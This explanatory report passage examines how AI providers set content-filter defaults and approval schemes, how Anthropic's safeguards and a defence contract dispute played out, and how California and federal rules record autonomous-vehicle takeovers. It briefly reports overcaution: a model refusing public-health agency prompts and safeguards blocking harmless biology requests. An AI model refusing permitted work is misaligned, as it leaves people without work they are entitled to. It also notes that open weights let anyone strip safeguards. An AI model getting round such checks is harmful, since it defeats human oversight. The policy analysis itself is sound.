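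Google says it leaves these filters off by default because of its models' "inherent safety." To check this, someone would have to send the same harmful requests with the filters on and off. If the trained model refuses everything the filters would have blocked, leaving the filters off does not reduce safety.

Customers can't easily run this check on their own traffic. On Google Cloud, a filter that is turned off doesn't return scores for each answer. Another setting returns the scores without blocking anything, but Google doesn't make it available to everyone.

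The Gemini API's filters also rate content by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how serious the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second worse. A customer who blocks only high-probability content may therefore let through some of the most serious material.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has been stricter. In May 2024, it blocked content of medium and high severity by default. According to the November 2024 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, any customer could change the threshold, but turning a filter off required approval. Only "managed" customers could apply for full control, and no new customers could gain that status at the time. An answer on Microsoft's question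 forum in May 2026 described a similar arrangement, in which customers can add their own filters but need special approval to disable the default one.

Anthropic's most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.2, has cybersecurity and biology safeguards that are on for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers whose work they disrupt can apply to have them adjusted.

| | Google, Gemini API (October 2026) | Microsoft, Azure OpenAI (2024) | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
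|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Adjustable filters off | Medium and high severity blocked | Cybersecurity and biology safeguards on |
| Customers can change alone | Every adjustable filter | The severity threshold | How their software handles a blocked request |
| Needs approval | None of the adjustable filters | Turning filters partly or fully off | Adjusted safeguards for security or life sciences work |
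| Customers can't change | Protection against core harms | The default filter, for customers who can't get approval | Safeguards outside the approved areas |

A studio that wants unfiltered dialogue for a villain would not have to switch anything off at Google, but would need Microsoft's approval to remove its filter completely. Many customers will probably keep the default setting, so the choice of default may matter more than the range of settings.

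### Why some customers need weaker filters

A patient may tell a doctor about drug use, abuse or thoughts of suicide. If a filter blocks those words in a transcript, the medical record will be incomplete where the doctor most needs it. A company that uses a model to sort abusive comments has a similar problem, because it has to send the model those comments. Security researchers look for the same weaknesses as attackers, so a filter that blocks attackers' questions will also block many of the researchers' questions.

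Approval lets these customers work while making it harder for others to get the same freedom by inventing an excuse. But applying takes effort. On Microsoft's forum, an organisation whose filters were blocking clinical phrases was advised to submit a risk assessment, evidence of compliance with health privacy law, details of its access controls, encryption and audit logs, and examples of the blocked phrases. A large hospital can put this together, but a small clinic may give up or move to a provider whose filters are off by default.

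### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. In most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. The protection therefore depends on whether the safeguards flag a request and how much less capable the substitute model is.

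Anthropic has already changed how often its safeguards trigger. In June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the first version's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. In August, the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If the cut removed only false alarms, at least that share of the earlier biology blocks were false alarms. We can't tell from the size of the cut whether some dangerous requests now get through as well.

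Testers who have the same model with and without safeguards can measure what the safeguards do. If they gave both versions the same dangerous tasks, any difference in success would come from the safeguards, because the versions are otherwise identical.

In Anthropic's product comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research, so Fable's safeguards seem to have little effect on ordinary scientific work. The comparison doesn't show how far they reduce the dangerous abilities they are meant to restrict, because it gives only Mythos's scores, such as 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, for two cybersecurity tests and one of protein design. Even if it included Fable's scores, tests with fixed questions would not show how Fable responds to someone who keeps rephrasing a request.

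### Removing the knowledge instead

The Chinese developer Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data so that the model would have less dangerous skill to begin with. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor scored 33%, so removing the material offset only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next.

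Unlike Anthropic's safeguards, this one applies equally to every customer, including security researchers who might have good reason to want the missing skill. It also works without a filter on Moonshot's servers, which matters because Moonshot published the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on 4 November, so anyone can run the model on their own machines.

Anyone with a model's openly released weights can remove its safeguards. The developer's test score of 81% therefore applies to the model as shipped, and a version modified since then may score higher. The developer also cannot count the modified copies, because nobody has to report them.

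### A limit that existed only in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave prompts a risk score but couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

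The usage policy for the department was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were set only by contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses"; Anthropic agreed to drop most limits but kept these two |
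| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract |
| 24 February | Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree |
| 27 February | President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
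| 9 March | Anthropic sued in two courts |
| 27 August | The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

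The department argued that it couldn't trust a supplier that wanted a say in its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and objected that it wanted "an approval role" in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

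The objection to the phone call is serious. A required call helped to delay treatment for four patients in the hospital trial of a nearly hard stop, and a commander may have much less time than a doctor. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues more broadly that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will be available.

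The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off is much weaker. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

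The appeals court's majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the designation reasonable, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A filter or trained refusals could cause such a shutdown, but a contract clause could not. There had been one case of unwanted refusals, in 2025, when the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that it had introduced the restrictions maliciously.

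The two courts ruled on designations under different laws, so one ruling can stand without the other, but the courts disagree about whether the government retaliated. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

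It is hard to tell whether the two limits ever restricted how the department used Claude. The department may have wanted to use Claude in ways the limits prohibited, or it may have objected to any supplier setting conditions. Hegseth stressed the second reason in his public statement, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, so it couldn't have known whether its limits changed anything.

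The department is now escaping the limits by changing suppliers, since a supplier's contract can limit only the work that the customer leaves with that supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, with October as the target.

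### How often customers lower safeguards

To judge how much adjustable safeguards protect people, we would need to know what share of requests run with each filter at each setting. A count of customers could mislead, because a few large ones may send most of the requests. For approval schemes, we would need to know how many applications the provider accepts and refuses, and how often it later withdraws access. We would also need to know how many customers turn on filters that are off by default.

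Google and Microsoft could probably calculate the first figure, since their own servers apply the settings. A provider could also run a switched-off filter on a sample of requests, without blocking anything, and count what it would have blocked. This would come closer to measuring the share of dangerous situations that filters cover, although the filter would miss some of them and customers might object on privacy grounds.

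None of the three companies appears to publish such data. Microsoft has some of the information needed, because it monitors customers for patterns of abuse and authorised employees may review flagged content. Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions shows how often Fable's safeguards triggered, but not how many customers had them adjusted or what those customers then did.

Providers may not have complete records either. Anthropic normally requires customers using Fable models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is building a system that would instead monitor data stored by the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their data, which leaves less evidence for later checks of how well the safeguards worked.

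## What reporting rules count and what they leave out

On 28 April 2026, California stopped requiring companies that test automated cars to report disengagements. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies would instead report other events, including system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking. Companies still have to report some takeovers, but those a driver makes out of caution will usually not appear in the state's data.

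### Why California dropped the disengagement reports

Companies had complained about the counts for years. In early 2020, Waymo and Cruise, then the two largest testers in the state, said publicly that the figures did not show how well their cars drove. The industry mainly objected that a company whose drivers took over at the first doubt looked worse than one whose drivers waited, and that any company could improve its figure by testing on easy roads.

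The California DMV came to agree and removed the reports because they did not provide "meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Stakeholders had also argued that companies were spending effort reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

The old rule covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required, though the department describes it as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. Some companies reported cautious takeovers anyway, so the department was right that the data contained many of them. Instead of dropping them, the state could have told companies to list them separately.

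The department's first formal draft, in April 2025, had kept disengagement reports for test cars. San Francisco's agencies wanted more data. SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) asked the state to calculate disengagement rates alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and stuck vehicles. It also asked for mileage broken down by place, road type and time of day, and for the same data from test cars and commercial services. SFMTA (2025), the city's transport agency, joined the police and fire departments in asking the state to keep publishing disengagements and to add the location of every reportable event. Campaigners had also defended the reports, which Consumer Watchdog had called critical to understanding the state of the technology.

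The revised draft of December 2025 removed them, according to the California DMV's *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles*. San Francisco's proposal would have addressed the complaint about easy roads, because driving on quiet highways can't improve a rate for city streets. But the counts would still have penalised cautious drivers.

### What companies report now

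A company's permit determines what it must report. The table combines the two sets of adopted rules with the schedule in the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

| Report | Test car with a driver | Driverless test car | Car in commercial or private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in response to a system failure | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, mainly for Level 3 cars |
| Immobilised vehicles | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
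| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Collisions | Within five days or monthly | Within five days or monthly | Within five days or monthly |

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when its performance is degraded. When a test driver takes over because of one, the company must report the date, time and coordinates, and categorize the cause, such as software, hardware, weather or the actions of other road users.

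The new rule is stricter than the old one in one respect, because companies must report these system failures whatever their simulations predict would have happened next. Waymo can therefore no longer use its simulations to leave out takeovers that follow such a failure.

A driverless car is immobilised if it stops in a travel lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The company reports how long the car stood there and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks. It also reports whether any of its other cars were stuck within 50 metres.

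**Hard braking.** The company must report when the system brakes at more than half the acceleration of gravity for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. It must name the kind of object the software was braking for, with "no recognized object" as an option. These reports could be a useful measure of false alarms. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, which needless braking can cause.

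Monthly or quarterly mileage reports make it possible to calculate rates, including for commercial services, which previously did not have to report mileage to the department. Collision reports use the federal format, and companies must keep filing them with the state even if the federal government cancels its own requirement.

The duty to report collisions began at once. Monthly reporting of the other events began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The department does not appear to have published any figures from them by early December. The reporting sections of the rules don't require it to publish any, and they let companies redact confidential business information if they justify doing so. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a 2024 bill, would have required the department to publish every report in an open electronic format, but the governor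 vetoed it. According to SFCTA, the governor objected to the timetable.

The last disengagement reports ended with November 2025, so takeovers during most of the following nine months may never appear in either the old series or the new one.

### The takeovers that drop out

If the test driver in the earlier example brakes for a van edging out of a driveway and nothing in the car has malfunctioned, the company has nothing to report. This is an improvement, because a company can now tell its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure without making its published record look worse.

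A driving system can make a dangerous mistake without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. In Tempe, Uber's software kept discarding the pedestrian's previous positions, as Uber had designed it to do. If the test driver had looked up and braked three seconds before impact, she would have prevented a death. If California's new rule had applied, Uber could have argued that it didn't have to report her takeover because no component had failed. A regulator could have answered that the software's performance was plainly degraded. But the company first decides whether to report, and if it doesn't, the department may never learn of the takeover.

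The hard-braking reports won't reliably fill this gap. They cover braking by the automated system, so an event may not be reportable if the driver takes over and brakes first. On a residential street with a 25 mph limit, even hard braking by the system doesn't count.

People outside the company can also no longer see whether precautionary takeovers are rising or falling. The old counts were ambiguous, but a sudden change in them gave a regulator a reason to ask what had caused it.

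### Remote help and driverless services

A driverless car has no test driver, but people may still help it. The new rules distinguish a *remote driver*, who steers or brakes the car from elsewhere, from a *remote assistant*, who gives it advice or a new goal while it keeps driving itself. For example, an assistant might confirm that the car can go round a parked lorry.

Companies must identify their remote assistants to the department and train them. They must also describe what triggers a request for help and how quickly help arrives. But the monthly and quarterly reports don't include the number of requests, so a car that needs advice every few miles can have the same record as one that needs it once a month.

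A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows why the definition of immobilisation matters. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, partly because the traffic signals were out. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call they waited on hold for 53 minutes. The cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot.

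A car that waits ten minutes and then drives on after remote advice does not count as immobilised under the definition, because nobody retrieved it or drove it. However, the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command as one way of clearing the lane, which suggests the department expects companies to report some of these cases. A company could report a night like that one as hundreds of immobilisations or as very few, depending on how it reads the rules.

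Driverless cars can also handle some faults themselves. If a car detects a failed sensor and parks safely at the kerb, neither report applies, because no human has taken over and no lane is blocked. Once the car is in commercial service, the company doesn't report hard braking either.

Most autonomous driving in California is now in such services. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with about 9 million test miles by all companies in the final year of disengagement reports. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, collects separate data on them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the commission's figures to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, with nearly half of Waymo's miles carrying no passenger. These figures help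 measure exposure, but they don't show how often a person had to help.

Other dangerous behaviour can also fall outside the reporting categories. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department barred Waymo from state freeways after its cars drove through construction zones. A car can do that without hitting anything or getting stuck. The department can still find out by demanding information about an incident, and since July 2026 police officers can issue a notice when an automated car breaks a traffic law. After a traffic stop, though, the company itself must pass the notice on to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

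### The federal crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Companies have five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or deploy an airbag. For automated driving systems, they also report minor crashes every month if the damage exceeds about $1,000. For Level 2 systems, they report only the more serious crashes.

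A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Without this window, the data would leave out crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds after a software error shut down its automated driving system, so it would have been wrong to classify the crash as an ordinary human one.

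The order does not count overrides. The federal data may include takeovers that came too late to prevent a crash, but it never includes those that prevented one, so nobody can use it to work out how often human supervision succeeds.

Crash reports aren't a good basis for comparing companies either. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that reports can be incomplete or unverified and that one crash can generate several. A manufacturer whose cars send it data after every crash will also learn of crashes that another manufacturer never hears about, so its record will look worse.

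The data collected under the order don't include miles driven, so they can't be used alone to calculate crash rates. The California State Assembly counts 1,352 reported crashes of automated vehicles in California since 2021, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but these differences mainly reflect where companies operate. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports that IIHS found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless cars in four cities than for human drivers, and that IIHS also found that the federal monitoring system needed improvement. A low crash rate is strong evidence about the safety of the whole service, including its remote helpers, but it doesn't show how much the helpers contributed.

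Redaction also removes details from published crash reports. SFMTA notes that NHTSA withholds the date and location of crashes, though Waymo publishes some of this information itself. Companies can also ask the agency to keep the written account of a crash confidential, and Tesla did so for its robotaxi crashes through 2025. Without the account, a reader may know that a car hit a fixed object at 8 mph but not whether a safety monitor or remote operator had intervened.

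### Tesla's zero

Tesla has a great many cars on the road but very little in the takeover record. Its Full Self-Driving software is a Level 2 system, and California's rules define an autonomous vehicle as one at Level 3 or above. A customer who grabs the wheel to stop the car from running a red light therefore creates no state record, just as under the old rules. Tesla's zero autonomous test miles in California in 2025 reflect its use of the testing permit, not how much driving its software did.

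If a Tesla driver reacts too late and the crash is serious, Tesla has to report it to NHTSA. We then know about the crash but not about the thousands of corrections other drivers may have made in similar situations.

It makes sense to treat the two kinds of system differently, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to intervene all the time and reports of every correction would overwhelm a regulator. A random sample of corrections would be enough. The new California rules do make it harder for companies to avoid reporting through the label they choose for a system, because the department can use demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage to determine the system's actual level.

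### What Cruise left out in 2023

A report can also arrive on time and in the right format but omit the most important fact. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

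The stop and the dragging are very different evidence about the car. The collision began with another driver's crime, and a careful human driver might not have avoided it, but the dragging happened because the car moved off with a person underneath it.

California's motor vehicle department said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, and it withdrew Cruise's permission to operate without drivers. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show the whole video but had a poor internet connection, and that they had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise's early crash reports to NHTSA also omitted it. The company later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

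Cruise never regained its driverless permit, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. The penalty for incomplete disclosure was therefore severe, but only because the full video existed and officials learned of it. For a cautious takeover on an empty street, officials would probably have had no source besides the company.

Current rules address part of the problem. California requires the full federal crash report, can demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and can suspend a permit over misleading information. In a case like Cruise's, the seconds after the collision matter more. The state can also request data from those seconds, but the rules leave it to the state to recognize that it needs them.

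### Recording laws in Europe

Some rules require cars to record overrides. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. Each car must have a device that logs when the system is switched on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating. The device also logs when emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and detected collisions occur.

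This log is a better record of individual overrides than California has ever required, because it includes those made out of caution and the company doesn't first decide which were important. But its main purpose is to help establish who was driving at a given moment. It stays in the car for investigators and others with a legal right to it, and the regulation doesn't provide for public statistics based on it. The log also doesn't record what the driver saw or why she acted.

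The EU's AI Act sets similar duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some that screen job applicants. Article 14, described earlier, requires that people overseeing such a system be able to override it. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and organisations using it must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars mostly remain under separate vehicle law.

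A log of this kind would let an organisation calculate how often its staff overrule the system, but the Act doesn't require it to calculate or publish this figure. Providers have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but as with crash reporting, this misses successful overrides because they prevent the incident that would have been reported.

### Do AI providers have to publish override rates?

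No law appears to require companies that provide AI models or agents to publish how often users override or disable safeguards or approve an agent's requests. A coding agent is not high-risk under the EU's AI Act merely because it can run commands. Under separate rules in the Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither set of rules requires companies to report approval rates for permission prompts or the share of sessions that run without them.

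The figures Anthropic and OpenAI have published on approvals are therefore voluntary. A company can choose when to publish, which users to include and what counts as an approval, and it can stop publishing if the numbers look bad. The figures are still useful because there would be almost no evidence about ordinary use without them. But they are a poor way to compare companies, and they allow no comparison with a rival that publishes nothing.

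### One drive under four rules

To see how the rules for cars differ, imagine a test car on a 40-minute drive with a driver at the wheel. Four things happen:

1. A cyclist wobbles near the lane, and the driver takes over although the car was already slowing.
2. A delivery lorry blocks the road. The car stops and asks a remote assistant, who confirms that it can go round.
3. A sensor fails, the car asks the driver to take over, and she does.
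4. With automated driving back on, another vehicle scrapes the bumper at a junction, causing $1,500 of damage.

| Event | California's old rule | California's new rule | Federal crash order | UN rule for Level 3 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious takeover | If the company judged that safety required it | Only if the company recognises a system failure | No | Logged in the car as an override |
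| Remote advice | No | No | No | No specific entry |
| Takeover after a sensor fault | Yes | Yes, monthly | No | Logged in the car |
| Minor collision | Yes, in a separate collision report | Yes | Yes, monthly | Logged in the car if it detects the impact |

The last column assumes a car and road that the UN rule covers. Under California's new rule, the public record of this drive could list only one sensor fault and one scraped bumper, if the department publishes it at all. It would omit the driver's quick reaction to the cyclist, the best evidence from the drive that she was paying attention.

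If the same car had been driverless, it would have handled the cyclist alone and perhaps parked after the sensor failed, so the collision might have been the only event reported. If a customer had made the drive in a Level 2 car, even the collision would have been too minor to require a report under the federal order.

### When a comparison is valid

Regulators collect these data to spot problems and enforce permits. Difficulties arise when someone uses them to rank companies. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making such a comparison first write an *evaluation contract* explaining how the data support the claim. Its five parts apply to takeover data as follows.

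- **The measure must match the claim.** A takeover rate reflects the driver as well as the car, so it can't stand alone as a measure of how safely the car drives.
- **The exposure must be known.** Forty takeovers mean little without the number of miles, or preferably the number of situations in which a takeover might have been needed.
- **The conditions must match.** A rate from sunny suburban streets supports no conclusion about a city centre in the rain.
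- **The events must enter the data in the same way.** If one company counts a driver's nervous tap on the brake and another doesn't, their rates differ before either car has done anything wrong.
- **The source must be open to checking.** The contract should state who had access to the data, who chose the comparison, and how independent they were of the result.

The last condition is awkward because the company running the system usually has the best data and the strongest interest in the answer. Lin and colleagues would still include companies, since outsiders often can't do the analysis without them, but suggest open methods, outside audits and controlled access to the data. The IIHS study of Waymo comes closer to this than a company's own analysis would, but it also depends on what companies report.

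The contract is a conceptual proposal, and Lin and colleagues haven't tested it on real data. It doesn't specify how closely two companies' conditions must match, and no two fleets will drive identical miles. I would still use some imperfect comparisons. A tenfold difference on similar roads, with the same definition, would be informative even if the weather differed. The five conditions help identify which differences could explain a gap, so that someone can check whether those differences are large enough to do so.

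### What a useful override report would contain

Meeting those conditions would make takeover rates comparable, but a safeguard's effect depends on what happens in dangerous situations, including those nobody noticed. An override report therefore needs some information that neither California nor any AI provider routinely publishes. The fields below are a suggested minimum.

| Field | For a test car | For an AI coding agent |
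|---|---|---|
| Every override, and who started it | Takeovers by the driver, the car or a remote operator | Refusals, interruptions and approvals given after a block |
| Whether a signal came first | A takeover request or none | A permission prompt or none |
| Exposure | Miles by type of road | Actions by type, such as deleting or sending |
| Coverage | Share of driving with each safeguard on | Share of actions that a person or classifier reviewed |
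| Severity | An independent reviewer's judgement of the danger | The same |
| Missed hazards | A reviewed sample of driving without takeovers | A reviewed sample of approved actions |
| Changes | New software, routes or definitions | New models, defaults or definitions |

Reports should include cautious overrides, but in a separate category. A regulator could then watch for sudden changes in how often they occur without treating each one as evidence that the car performed badly. Simulations should be listed with the event they concern, along with their assumptions, but should never be used to decide whether the event is reported.

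Companies will object to the cost, and to publishing details that might help competitors or identify users. Both concerns are reasonable but manageable. A regulator could receive exact locations and publish only the city and type of road. An AI provider could report on a random sample of sessions from users who have agreed to share data, without publishing anyone's code.

The sample of missed hazards would take more work than any other field, because someone has to review hours of uneventful driving or thousands of harmless commands to find a few mistakes. It is also the hardest field to do without, because an inattentive test driver can look excellent in all the others until something goes wrong.
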